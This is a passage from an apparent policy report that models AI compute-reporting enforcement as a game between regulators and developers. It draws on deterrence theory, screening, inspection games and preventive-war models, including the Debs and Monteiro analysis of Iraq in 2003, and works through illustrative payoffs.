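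A threat can also weaken if the target fears that it will be punished even if it complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, point out that coercion needs both a credible threat and a credible assurance that compliance will be met with restraint. In the example with 5 per cent determined developers, this assurance is credible because a developer that the regulator has not caught in a breach has only a 2.6 per cent chance of being determined, so the regulator does not want to act against it.

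If 40 per cent of developers were determined, the corresponding figure would be 25 per cent. The regulator would then prefer to sanction even a developer it had not caught in any breach, and a limited developer would have little reason to comply. In the European Union, the law partly protects developers that comply from being sanctioned anyway, because the Commission can fine a provider only for an infringement or a failure to cooperate. It would still be sensible for the Commission to show that a punctual, honest notification does not by itself make a developer a suspect.

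### What could decide between the outcomes

The payoffs allow both outcomes, and which one occurs depends largely on how common deliberate breaches already are. Suppose 5 per cent of developers are determined. If fewer than about 22 per cent of limited developers break the rule, whether on purpose or by mistake, a breach raises the regulator's belief that the developer is determined above 19 per cent, and the regulator wants to punish. If more than that break it, a breach is too weak a sign of determination to justify the sanction.

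A limited developer that is unsure how the regulator will react should obey the rule, since a chance of punishment above one in thirteen is enough to deter it. If most developers are unsure, their caution moves the population towards the severe outcome.

But a developer also has to guess what other developers think. If it believes that the rest of the industry routinely files late, it will expect the regulator to see its own late notice as routine. Chassang and Padro i Miquel, in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, examine how such doubts affect conflicts in which fear is itself a motive for fighting. In their model, weapons always strengthen deterrence when both sides have complete information and can coordinate easily. When the players assess their situation differently, adding weapons can strengthen deterrence at some levels and weaken it at others. A developer has no comparable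 reason to strike first, so the result does not carry over directly, but it does suggest that raising the maximum fine is an unreliable way to reach the severe outcome if developers disagree about how the regulator will use it.

Early cases probably matter most, since they are the only evidence developers have of how the regulator will respond. When a rule is new, many breaches are honest mistakes, and a regulator can sensibly overlook them. Developers may then learn to expect leniency and break the rule on purpose, even after honest mistakes have become rare. The European Commission prefers dialogue and has issued no fines so far, so many developers probably expect a mild response to a late notification.

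A regulator can overlook a breach without appearing weak. *When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian 2024) models a small attack that a larger one can follow, and treats appeasement as not responding, which is the less burdensome choice. In a pooling equilibrium of this model, the usual view that appeasement signals weakness and invites further attacks is wrong. If a strict regulator and a timid one would both overlook the first late notice, overlooking it does not reveal which one is in office. A regulator may also have good reasons to let some cases go, as *Rational Appeasement* (Treisman 2004) argues for states with limited resources and several challengers. But such reasons are less convincing for the thirtieth late notice than for the first few.

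The regulator could help developers settle on the severe outcome by announcing it. If developers believe the announcement, limited ones comply, the remaining breaches become suspicious, and the regulator wants to follow through, unlike in the earlier backward induction, where the announcement was empty. A fixed starting date would help by separating new breaches from those committed when everyone expected leniency.

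A regulator that did not intend to act on the announcement would still make it, because the regulator gains whenever developers comply. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a defender whose type is hidden chooses signals to keep a challenger away. In a version where signals only use up resources, a defender that can commit to a plan for sending them does better than one that cannot. Without commitment, the type that gains less from fighting would abandon the plan whenever a different signal suited it better. A regulator's announcement uses almost no resources, so developers have even less reason to believe it. The announcement can point them towards one of the two outcomes, but they will probably wait to see what happens to the first company that ignores it.

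### Does a reporting breach have military value?

Failing to report a training run only keeps the regulator from examining the run while it could still intervene. The developer gains no extra computing power, so the closest thing to military value that a determined developer gets from the breach is time and secrecy.

Breaches differ in how much time and secrecy they give a developer. A hidden cluster or a notification two months late would give a determined developer plenty of both, but a notification five days late, for a model already on sale, hides nothing. A determined developer would have no reason to risk a severe sanction for those five days, so such a breach is almost certainly an accident. If determined and limited developers made this mistake equally often, the regulator's belief that the developer is determined would stay at 5 per cent, and the regulator should do nothing drastic.

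A breach that does very little harm can thus justify a severe sanction, but only if it is useful to someone with a dangerous project. In the example, it must be worth more than 50 to a determined developer, because the regulator catches the breach half the time and leaves the developer at −50. The breach must also offer something that formal compliance does not. If a determined developer could continue its project after sending a false notification on time, it would formally comply to hide the project.

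Another difference is that the defender in the reconstructed war model sees the transgression happen, while a regulator may never learn of an unreported run. Models of hidden arming address this problem directly. The example accounts for it only through its 50 per cent chance of detection.

### Would any developer risk the sanction?

A belligerent challenger, a state that plans a war, accepts the risk mainly because it expects to fight sooner or later. That reason is weaker for an AI developer, which usually does not expect to fight a government. A company cannot resist a government by force, its directors may face personal consequences, and it often rents its chips from other firms that would obey an order to switch them off.

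A determined developer may still take the risk if it thinks it can escape punishment. In the example, the breach is worthwhile for the developer as long as the regulator detects fewer than about 71 per cent of breaches. Such a developer might have a government's protection, plan to leave the country, or believe that its finished model would make it too powerful or too useful to punish. Nobody outside the companies can say how common these developers are, and the 5 per cent in the example is invented.

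Suppose better detection lets the regulator catch 80 per cent of breaches. If it always punished them, a determined developer would expect a payoff of −16 from breaking the rule and would comply like everyone else. The only remaining breaches would be accidents. The regulator's belief after a breach would then fall back to 5 per cent, and it would no longer want to punish. Determined developers would notice this and start to break the rule again.

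In equilibrium, each determined developer then breaks the rule about 4.5 per cent of the time, just often enough to keep the regulator's belief at 19 per cent. The regulator punishes about 88 per cent of the breaches it detects. This is a good result for the regulator because determined developers now comply most of the time. But the threat cannot deter them completely, because if they never broke the rule, the regulator would have no reason to carry it out. Only an arrangement that committed the regulator to punish could prevent their remaining breaches.

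Some developers might risk a fine for money alone. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion expects the safety duties that follow a notification to delay a product by four weeks, and each week of sales is worth €100 million. Not notifying the Commission therefore gains it €400 million. If the Commission detects half of such breaches and always imposes the maximum fine of €600 million, the expected fine is only €300 million, so the company breaks the rule even though it has no dangerous project.

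The regulator cannot use the test to tell this company from a determined developer, since both are willing to risk a severe sanction. In the example, the threat is credible as long as no more than about one developer in five is of this commercial kind. Above that share, a breach no longer raises the regulator's belief to 19 per cent. A sanction that falls heavily on a commercial product, such as an order to withdraw the model from sale, would deter some of these companies and so make the remaining breaches more informative.

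### What else changes when the defender is a regulator

In the war model, fighting early prevents the larger attack or at least weakens it. The example likewise assumes that the sanction completely removes the later loss of 100, but a real sanction may not. A fine leaves the developer with its chips, staff and model, and a determined developer might treat the fine as an expense.

The regulator's decision depends heavily on how often the sanction stops a dangerous project. If the regulator believes there is an 84 per cent chance that the project is dangerous, punishing is worthwhile only if the sanction stops at least 23 per cent of the dangerous projects it is used against. If it stopped one in five, punishing would save about 18 on average but lose 20, so the regulator would not punish even a very suspicious breach. The Commission's powers to fine a developer and remove its model from the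 market might be enough against a developer that needs European customers. They are much weaker if the danger comes from a model that the developer means to use only inside the company. The regulator then has less reason to impose a fine, so the threat of one is less credible.

A regulator with its own agenda could also abuse the test. Gurantz's dissertation, *Crisis Bargaining and War Initiation Before a Domestic Audience*, finds that minor incidents can reveal a lot about an adversary's intentions under certain conditions. But governments can also bait an adversary into such an incident and use it to deceive the public into authorising a war. Similarly, an agency that already wanted to stop a developer could demand a complicated filing at short notice and present the missed deadline as proof of bad intentions. Many honest developers would have missed the deadline too, so missing it would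 prove very little. Clear definitions and reasonable deadlines protect companies from this kind of abuse and make a breach better evidence of a developer's intentions.

Unlike a government going to war, a regulator has to persuade a court, even when it acts in good faith. At a belief of 84 per cent, about one severe sanction in six falls on a developer that made an honest mistake. That figure of 84 per cent also depends on a claim about what other developers would have done, which the developer's lawyers can dispute without explaining their client's conduct. A judge who considered only the harm of a late form when deciding whether a fine was proportionate would weigh the fine against a loss of 1, although the regulator had imposed it to avoid an expected loss of 85.

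## Sorting developers when some breaches are honest mistakes

The regulator can justify a severe sanction in court only if a breach distinguishes determined developers from limited ones. Whether it does depends on the terms of the rule, because a developer decides whether to report by weighing the drawbacks of reporting against those of staying silent. Economists first analyzed this kind of screening in insurance and regulated monopolies, and the application to compute reporting below is original.

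### Terms that one type accepts and the other refuses

In 1976 Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz described insurers that cannot tell high-risk customers from low-risk ones. Asking customers doesn't help, because they would all claim to be low-risk, but an insurer can sort them by offering full cover at a high rate and partial cover at a low rate. High-risk customers expect to need the missing cover, so they buy the full policy, while low-risk customers take the cheaper one. The partial policy must leave out enough cover to put off high-risk customers, so low-risk customers end up with less insurance than they would buy if they could prove they were low-risk.

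David Baron and Roger Myerson applied similar reasoning to regulation in 1982. In their model, a regulator sets a monopolist's price, but only the firm knows its costs, and it has reason to exaggerate them. The regulator can make honesty worthwhile by tying both the price and a subsidy to the cost the firm reports. A low-cost firm then earns more than it would if the regulator knew its costs. In both models the terms reveal the type, but they leave someone worse off than if the type were already known.

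A compute-reporting rule offers a developer two options, to report or to stay silent. In the running example, reporting costs a limited developer the 2 it would have saved by breaking the rule. It costs a determined developer 120, because inspectors would find the project and stop it. Let g be this cost of reporting, p the chance that the regulator detects and punishes silence, and S the developer's loss when it does. A developer prefers silence when

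(1 − p) × g > p × S.

When p is one half, a developer stays silent if g is larger than S, so any penalty between 2 and 120 separates the types. Both types stay silent if the penalty is below 2, and neither would if it were above 120 and the regulator always punished. The example's penalty of 50 falls within this range. If the regulator caught only one breach in ten, the range would rise to between 18 and 1,080.

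A uniform duty to notify can reveal a developer's type if obeying it burdens one type far more than the other. The economist Roland Fryer, in an opinion article summarised in *WSJ Opinion*, argues that the EU AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law put uniform burdens on companies and reveal nothing about their risks. That is too pessimistic about the duty to notify, though it is right when the duty burdens everybody equally, as it would if the regulator filed notifications without reading them.

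Suppose a determined developer sends a false notification, and the regulator detects the lie with probability v. The developer gets 120 if the lie works and −50 if it fails, so it expects 120 − 170 × v. Staying silent gives it 35. Lying is therefore better whenever v is below one half, and one half is also the regulator's chance of detecting silence. A regulator that searches hard for missing reports but seldom checks the ones it receives will lead determined developers to file false ones. Only limited developers will then fail to report, and the regulator will have no reason to punish missing reports severely.

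### Screening with unreliable evidence

Checks on reports can also go wrong. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a regulator can screen AI providers using only a limited sample of test results. In its model, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which sets a price cap that depends on the test results. The regulator wants every compliant provider, and no non-compliant one, to find a licence worth more than the fee.

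An imperfect test can still separate honest providers from those that falsify records. Suppose entry costs 10, and a licence is worth 12 if an auditor finds the provider's compute records consistent and nothing if not. An honest provider that passes 95 per cent of the time expects 11.4, so it enters. A provider with falsified records that passes half the time expects 6, so it stays out.

Singh and colleagues prove that such licences exist only if the set of non-compliant patterns of evidence is closed and convex. Convexity means that a random mixture of two non-compliant patterns also counts as non-compliant. Without convexity, a provider could mix two violations into a record that passes.

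A rule with several requirements can easily fail this condition. Suppose a regulator allows an average error of up to 10 per cent in a developer's records of training runs, and the same in its records of cluster use. A developer understates its training runs by 18 per cent in half its projects and its cluster use by 18 per cent in the other half. Each project would fail if tested alone, but both averages are 9 per cent, so the developer passes both tests. The regulator could prevent this by testing each project separately.

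The model differs from compute reporting in an important way. In the model, non-compliant providers stay out of the market, which achieves the regulator's aim. But a developer that wants a dangerous AI model for its own use might never have intended to enter the market, in which case losing a licence would not deter it.

### Why honest developers count FLOP differently

Limited developers can break the rule even when they accept its terms, because a FLOP total is an estimate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a provider to choose its own method if, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used as many as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold for notification.

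Engineers can calculate training compute from the chips' speed and running time or from the model's parameters and training tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the two methods for 23 models and found that their results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

Small errors in the inputs can produce gaps of this size. Large training runs typically achieve between 20 and 60 per cent of the chips' peak speed. A developer that assumes 30 per cent but achieves 45 per cent will understate its total by a third. Chips also run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so an engineer who reads the wrong line of a data sheet can be out by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both estimates, since a large gap between them may point to a false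 report. But a gap of a factor of 1.4 should not cause alarm.

Developers can also disagree about what to count. The guidelines count fine-tuning. They also count the computation used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by another model), unless the data is publicly accessible. Providers may leave out safety tests and experiments that only taught the staff something. Erben and colleagues would also leave out generating reusable synthetic data, although they acknowledge that a recital of the Act lists it. The table applies both approaches to an invented project.

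| Work | Amount (10^24 FLOP) | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.4 | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.3 | Count | Leave out |
| Fine-tuning | 0.6 | Count | Count |
| Abandoned experimental run | 2.0 | Leave out | Leave out |
| Safety tests | 0.3 | Leave out | Leave out |
| Total to compare with the threshold of 10 | | 10.3 | 9.0 |

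The developer has to notify the Commission, but an engineer who followed the external study would conclude that it does not. An engineer who followed the guidelines could still make a mistake. The guidelines require developers to count the compute used to generate synthetic data that they later discarded. If this developer kept one sample in ten and counted only the samples it kept, its total would be about 9.1 and it would file nothing. Repeated runs can cause similar mistakes. The developer leaves the abandoned run out of the total if its staff only learned from it, but must add the run's 2.0 if it used the parameters as the starting point for the main run.

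Timing is another source of mistakes. Under the guidelines, a provider should estimate the total computation before the main training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the total throughout the model's life, even after release. A team that fine-tunes a released model a year later could push it over the threshold without knowing how much computation the original team had used.

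A regulator can rule out some of these excuses. According to earlier research that Erben and colleagues cite, the two estimation methods give results that differ by at most a factor of two, even when outsiders must guess some of the inputs. Poor measurement can explain an unreported run slightly above 10^25 FLOP, but hardly one of 5 × 10^25. The regulator could reserve severe sanctions for runs above, say, 2 × 10^25 and treat smaller excesses as probable mistakes. Determined developers could then hide runs up to that size, so the tolerance is worth having only if models trained with that much compute are not very dangerous. The tolerance would not help with late notifications, because a developer can misread a deadline whatever the size of its run.

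### How many accidents the threat can survive

In the example with 5 per cent determined developers, the regulator's belief after a breach drops below the required 19 per cent once the accident rate passes about 22 per cent.

| Accident rate | Regulator's belief after a breach | Share of punished developers that are innocent | Innocent developers punished, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 16% | 5 |
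| 5% | 51% | 49% | 24 |
| 10% | 34% | 66% | 48 |
| 20% | 21% | 79% | 95 |
| 25% | 17% | None punished | 0 |

The threat to punish therefore remains credible even at accident rates that make punishment unfair. At an accident rate of 20 per cent, the regulator still prefers to punish because it loses so much by missing a determined developer, but about four in five of the developers it punishes have made an honest mistake. A court would probably object at an accident rate well below the one at which the regulator would stop punishing. If developers expect the court to object, the threat is credible only up to the accident rate that judges will tolerate, which could be far below 22 per cent.

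No regulator appears to have published an accident rate for compute reporting. The rate is probably higher for companies close to the threshold and for first-time filers. Regulators can lower it with worked examples, a standard calculation tool or quick answers to questions. These measures help honest developers and make the remaining breaches more suspicious.

People who design arms inspections face the same difficulty. *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a chapter on verification, notes that the inspector and the inspected party both benefit from avoiding false alarms. Similarly, a mistaken sanction harms both the regulator and a limited developer. But a determined developer may gain from one if the publicity makes the regulator more cautious in the next case.

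### When determined developers behave like limited ones

A regulator might try to solve the problem of accidents with a penalty so large that determined developers obey too. Suppose that a punished breach now costs the developer 200 instead of 50, while imposing the sanction still costs the regulator 20. If the regulator always punishes what it detects, a determined developer expects

½ × 120 + ½ × (−200) = −40

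and does better by complying. But, as in the earlier case of 80 per cent detection, only accidents would then remain, so the regulator would stop punishing and determined developers would start to break the rule again.

So neither always punishing nor never punishing is stable while limited developers try to comply. In the stable outcome, called a mixed equilibrium, the regulator punishes some of the breaches it detects, and some determined developers break the rule. Each side acts just often enough to leave the other indifferent between its two options.

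Let r be the share of detected breaches that the regulator punishes. Since it detects half of all breaches, a determined developer escapes with probability 1 − r/2. Breaking the rule is then worth

120 × (1 − r/2) − 200 × r/2 = 120 − 160 × r.

This equals zero, the value of complying, when r is 0.75. Every determined developer would break the rule if the regulator punished less often than that, and none would if it punished more often.

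Now let b be the share of determined developers that break the rule. With an accident rate of 1 per cent among the limited ones, the regulator is indifferent between punishing and doing nothing when

0.05 × b / (0.05 × b + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.19.

This gives a b of about 0.045, so about 4.5 per cent of determined developers break the rule, deliberately or by accident, and the regulator punishes 75 per cent of the breaches it detects. Limited developers still try to comply, because they would expect to lose about 74 from a deliberate breach.

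This can happen without anyone choosing at random. Determined developers may gain different amounts from secrecy, so that only those with the most to gain take the risk. The regulator may pursue cases according to its workload or the strength of its evidence, as long as developers cannot predict which ones it will drop.

The larger penalty cuts the regulator's average loss per developer from 3.1 to about 0.2. But because it deters determined developers, most of those still punished are honest. Among 10,000 developers, the regulator would punish about 298 with the penalty of 50, of which 48 would be innocent. With the larger penalty, it would punish about 44, of which 36 would be innocent. Fewer innocent developers are punished under the larger penalty, but their share of those punished rises from 16 to 81 per cent.

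### What inspection games add

The result resembles a standard finding about inspection games. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, defines these as models in which an inspector verifies that another party obeys legal rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and to detect any that occur as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the field to 1960s arms control analysis and survey later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

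Avenhaus and colleagues treat inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. A statistician decides whether data are unusual enough to reject an innocent explanation, and accepts some risk of a false alarm in order to miss fewer real effects. An inspector makes the same trade-off, but the party being inspected can plan its conduct around the test. For example, if a determined developer knew that the regulator ignored notifications less than two weeks late, it would plan to notify thirteen days late.

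In a mixed equilibrium, each side's behaviour depends on what would make the other side indifferent between its options, so changing the numbers in the example has some surprising results.

| Change to the example with a penalty of 200 | Determined developers that break the rule | Detected breaches that the regulator punishes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 75% |
| Penalty rises to 400 | 4.5% | 46% |
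| Detection rises from 50% to 80% | 4.5% | 47% |
| Accident rate rises from 1% to 2% | 8.9% | 75% |
| Regulator's loss from punishing rises from 20 to 40 | 12% | 75% |

Doubling the penalty lets the regulator deter determined developers while punishing less often, but it doesn't reduce the number that break the rule. Better detection doesn't reduce that number either, although it lets the regulator stop more of the projects that go ahead. Halving the accident rate would halve the number of deliberate breaches, because determined developers would have fewer honest mistakes to hide behind. When determined developers already comply most of the time, clearer counting rules may deter them better than a higher maximum fine.

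In many inspection games, the inspector acts unpredictably because it has too few staff to look everywhere. In this example, the regulator is undecided about punishing a breach it has already found, and hiring more inspectors would not make it more willing to punish. An inspector can gain by announcing a strategy and committing to it, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership, but a regulator would need a way to make that commitment binding.

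Recent work on AI audits covers parts of this problem. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an operator that must remove the influence of certain data from an AI model, and an auditor that makes unannounced checks. Each acts without seeing the other's choice, and the auditor may miss a violation. The auditor already knows the model's relevant characteristics, though, so the game has hidden actions but not the hidden types that matter in compute reporting.

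*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient audit policies by assuming that the worst possible equilibrium will occur. A regulator taking the same approach to compute reporting would have to plan for the lenient outcome, in which every developer expects to escape punishment. The paper leaves noisy or partial verification, of which FLOP estimates are a clear example, to future research.

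### When honest developers stay away

A larger penalty also burdens developers that try to comply. With a penalty of 50 and an accident rate of 1 per cent, a limited developer faces an expected penalty of 0.25 for its honest mistakes. With a penalty of 200, the expected penalty rises to 0.75, even though the regulator punishes only three-quarters of the breaches it detects. These amounts are small, but at higher accident rates an honest developer might prefer to avoid the regulated activity.

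An informal model posted on an online forum in 2026 examines this dilemma for a voluntary system of AI regulation. Its author had no formal training in game theory, and the numbers are illustrative, but the structure is useful. A developer can join and obey the rules, join and cheat, or stay outside and receive a payoff of zero. Membership is worth 0.48, and obeying lowers the payoff by 0.20. A cheater avoids that loss and gains a further 0.35, less 0.10 for hiding the violation. A cheater has a 50 per cent chance of being sanctioned, and an honest member has a 6 per cent chance of being sanctioned by mistake.

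If F is the size of the fine, obeying is better than cheating when

(0.50 − 0.06) × F > 0.35 + 0.20 − 0.10,

so the fine must exceed about 1.02. Joining is better than staying outside when

0.48 − 0.20 > 0.06 × F,

so the fine must be below about 4.67. Anything in that range keeps honest developers in the system and makes them obey.

The model starts with a fine of 1.46, at which obeying is 0.19 better than either cheating or staying outside. Raising the fine by half increases the advantage over cheating to 0.51 but lowers the advantage over staying outside to 0.15. Larger fines thus deter cheating but also discourage honest developers from joining. Raising the detection of cheaters by half deters cheating slightly more than raising the fine by half, and does not discourage honest developers.

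At the starting values, the fine could triple before honest developers left, so it does fairly little to discourage them from taking part. The discouragement becomes serious when the regulator makes more mistakes. If the chance of sanctioning an honest developer rose from 6 to about 19 per cent, the smallest fine that prevents cheating would equal the largest fine that keeps honest developers in the system. Above that error rate, no fine could do both.

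The model assumes that the regulator always carries out its sanctions, which is uncertain when the breach is small. It also has only one developer, whose values are known, so there are no limited and determined types to sort. And joining is not voluntary under the AI Act for a company that sells a covered AI model in Europe, though the company can still release the AI model elsewhere, delay its European launch or keep its training just below 10^25 FLOP. Companies with little business in Europe would find these options easiest, and some of them may be honest developers that do not trust their own FLOP count.

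## When an unreported training run shifts power

The running example treats a dangerous project as a fixed loss of 100, which the regulator either prevents or suffers. But a finished model could also weaken the regulator. Its developer might move copies to countries where the regulator has no authority, or sell it to ministries that soon depend on it. A sanction that would have deterred the company before the model was finished might then have little effect.

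A regulator that expects this has a reason to act early, apart from any wish to punish a missing report. Political scientists study the same reasoning in preventive war, where a state attacks because it expects its opponent to be stronger later. Their results concern states, and the application to training runs below, including its numbers, is this report's own.

### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

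Two states that both want a territory would do better to divide it than to fight over it, because war destroys things they both value. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), explained one reason they sometimes fight anyway. A state that will be stronger next year can promise to keep its demands modest, but once it is stronger it will do better by demanding more, and no higher authority can hold it to that promise. The weakening state foresees this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. This can happen even if neither side misjudges the other or hides anything.

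Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, puts the problem in a model with two periods. In each period the rising state proposes a division of the territory, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole territory from then on. Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now and p₂ its chance in the next period. Let c be what a war costs the declining state, and δ the weight, between 0 and 1, that this state gives to the next period. No peaceful equilibrium exists when

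p₂ > [(1 + δ) × p₁ + (1 − δ) × c] / δ.

Suppose the territory is worth 1 in each period, δ is 0.9, c is 0.1 and the rising state has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war today. The right-hand side is then about 0.64, so peace fails if that chance is about to rise above 64 per cent.

The declining state fights if the rising state's chance of winning a war will increase to 80 per cent. Fighting now gives it an expected 0.7 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.23, while waiting gives it at most 1.09. If it waits, it can receive at most the whole territory today, worth 1. Tomorrow it will get only what its remaining threat of war can secure, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, or 0.09 after the weighting. The rising state would promise a larger share tomorrow in return for being left alone today, but the declining state has no reason to believe it.

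The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the rising state's chance of winning had increased gradually over many periods, that state could have compensated its opponent a little at a time. Chadefaux also credits Powell with showing that the advantage of striking first is a case of the same problem. A state that holds back lets its opponent strike first, which shifts power towards the opponent.

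### Bargaining over power itself

Chadefaux thinks this explanation overlooks that a state whose future strength would frighten its neighbour into war could give up some of that strength. He changes the model so that each offer covers shares of both territory and military resources, and the resources determine who would win a war. War then never occurs in equilibrium, however large or rapid the expected shift. In the example, the rising state could give up enough weapons to keep its chance of winning at 50 per cent. The declining state could then get as much as 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.36 from peace, more than the 1.23 it expects from war.

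States do make such bargains. Chadefaux mentions the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the deal over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the 2002 withdrawal of Indian and Pakistani troops from their common border. He also mentions France's decision on 30 July 1914 to pull its troops ten kilometres back from the German border. Germany declared war on France four days later, so such a concession can also be too small or too late.

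The argument works best for power that somebody chooses to acquire. A government can cancel a battleship programme, but a country whose economy grows faster than its neighbour's becomes stronger without any single decision that the neighbour could bargain about. Both kinds of shift occur in AI. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and Heim (2024) note in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that better algorithms could greatly reduce the compute needed to train an advanced model. If so, a regulator that watches only very large runs will see less each year, even if every developer obeys the law. But a developer chooses whether to begin a particular training run, and can postpone it, make it smaller, or pause it at agreed points so that inspectors can test the unfinished model.

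Such a bargain may still require a party to give up too much. Chadefaux lists third parties, domestic politics and problems of fungibility among the things that can increase the sacrifice. A developer that shrinks its run may lose customers to a rival that agreed to nothing. His basic model also assumes that weapons are useful only in war, whereas a cluster that could train a dangerous model also earns its owner ordinary revenue. Bargaining can also fail when one side cares much more about the future than the other. A startup that will run out of money by the summer may not give up a training run to keep good relations with the regulator next year.

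Chadefaux assumes complete information, so each side knows what the other has and what it is building. A developer can hardly negotiate the size of an unreported training run with a regulator that doesn't know the run exists.

### When the investment is hidden

In *Known Unknowns* (*International Organization*, 2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model hidden investment in weapons. One state first decides whether to invest. It pays immediately, but the weapons strengthen it only later. Its rival cannot see the decision and receives only an imperfect signal of it, such as an intelligence report. The rival then either attacks or proposes a peaceful division, which the first state can accept or refuse. If the rival does not attack, any weapons under construction are completed and shift the balance of power.

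The rival has a reason to attack only if the shift would hurt it more than the war. In a simplified form, let E be the rival's loss from the shift, c its loss from a preventive war, and q its belief that the other state is arming. It attacks when

q × E > c.

This condition has the same form as the one for when a regulator should punish a suspicious breach. In that example q came from a fixed share of determined developers, but here it depends on states' choices, since any state might arm if it expected to get away with it.

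If c is larger than E, the first state may arm, and its rival will tolerate the result. If E is larger than c and the rival can see every investment, the rival would attack any weapons programme, and the first state, knowing this, never starts one. A shift in power large and rapid enough to cause war if it simply happened therefore does not occur when a state would have to choose it in plain view. Peace also holds when the rival sees only an imperfect signal, provided the signal reveals hidden programmes often enough.

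When the signal is poor, in equilibrium the first state sometimes arms and its rival sometimes attacks without conclusive evidence. If the rival attacked only on clear evidence, the first state would be tempted to finish its weapons in secret and present them as a fait accompli. But if the state always armed, the rival would attack even without evidence. And if the state never armed, the rival would have no reason to attack, so the state would again gain from arming in secret.

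Some of the states attacked in this way have built nothing. Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to fall on states that are not arming. This follows from the condition above, because when a state would lose little by going to war, a weak suspicion is enough to justify attacking. States at risk of attack respond by arming less often, until the suspicion against them is only just strong enough to make the rival willing to attack, and a suspicion that weak is wrong more often.

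### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro apply the model to the American invasion of Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was more advanced than Western intelligence agencies had believed, and dismantled it. The inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002, so for nearly four years the United States had little direct evidence of what Iraq was doing.

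In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's analysts disagreed. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the United Nations Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revival. The invasion began about two weeks later. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country on behalf of the American government and its allies, concluded that the programme had ended in 1991.

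Debs and Monteiro argue that American leaders expected a war to be far less damaging than living alongside a nuclear-armed Iraq and could not rule out a hidden programme, so ambiguous evidence was enough for them to attack. Their model helps explain why a very powerful state, which can expect to win with few losses, would attack a much weaker one without proof.

One case can't establish the theory, and this one can be explained in other ways. Officials who wanted the war for different reasons could have used the uncertainty as a pretext, and the quality of the signal would then have made little difference. The model also assumes that the cost of war is known, but the American government badly underestimated it. A government that underestimates the cost will act on weaker evidence than it should. If a regulator believed that a stop order would cost it 5 when the true cost was 20, it would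 act at a suspicion of 5 per cent instead of 20 per cent.

Iraq's own conduct also made the signal harder to interpret. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he had unconventional weapons, and the United States saw the same ambiguity. AI developers likewise hide the details of their training from competitors, so a regulator may find it hard to tell commercial secrecy from an attempt to hide an unreported run.

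### From a weapons programme to a training run

| In Debs and Monteiro's model | In compute reporting | What the comparison loses |
|---|---|---|
| A state invests in weapons | A developer starts a large run without reporting it | The run may produce an ordinary commercial model |
| The weapons take time to build | Training takes weeks or months | A half-trained model may already be useful |
| The rival receives an imperfect signal | The regulator finds a discrepancy, for example between reported compute and electricity use | Honest errors in counting also cause discrepancies |
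| The rival launches a preventive war | The regulator orders the developer to stop | The order needs a legal basis, and a court can lift it |
| The balance of power changes | The developer becomes harder to regulate | This may never happen |

Suppose a developer loses 10 by carrying out a hidden run and gains 130 if nobody stops it. A stop order makes the developer lose 40, whether or not it has hidden anything, because the order also halts its lawful work. A successful hidden run is worth 120 to the developer and a stopped one −50, as for the determined developer in the earlier example. The regulator loses 100 if a hidden run succeeds and 20 if it issues a stop order. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the missing report itself does no harm. The regulator notices a discrepancy in half of all hidden runs, and for now we assume that honest developers never cause one.

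If the regulator noticed every hidden run, it would stop them all, and no developer would start one. If it noticed only 50 per cent of them and acted only on discrepancies, a hidden run would be worth 35 to a developer, so every developer with these payoffs would hide one. A clean record would then be no evidence of compliance, and the regulator would want to stop every developer.

In equilibrium, a third of developers hide a run, and the regulator stops 78 per cent of developers with clean records. No real agency could behave like this, but the reasoning leads here when nobody restrains the side that feels threatened. Only the regulator's loss from issuing an order varies across the table.

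| Regulator's loss from a stop order | Developers that hide a run | Orders without evidence that hit an honest developer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 50% |
| 20 | 33% | 80% |
| 10 | 18% | 90% |
| 5 | 10% | 95% |

Cheaper orders reduce the number of hidden runs. But the regulator still stops 78 per cent of developers with clean records in every row, because that figure depends on the developers' payoffs. As orders get cheaper, a growing share of the developers it stops are innocent.

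These figures assume that any developer would hide a run if it stood to gain. If only 5 per cent of developers are determined to do so, as before, the chance that one with a clean record is hiding a run is 2.6 per cent, which is low enough that the regulator leaves it alone.

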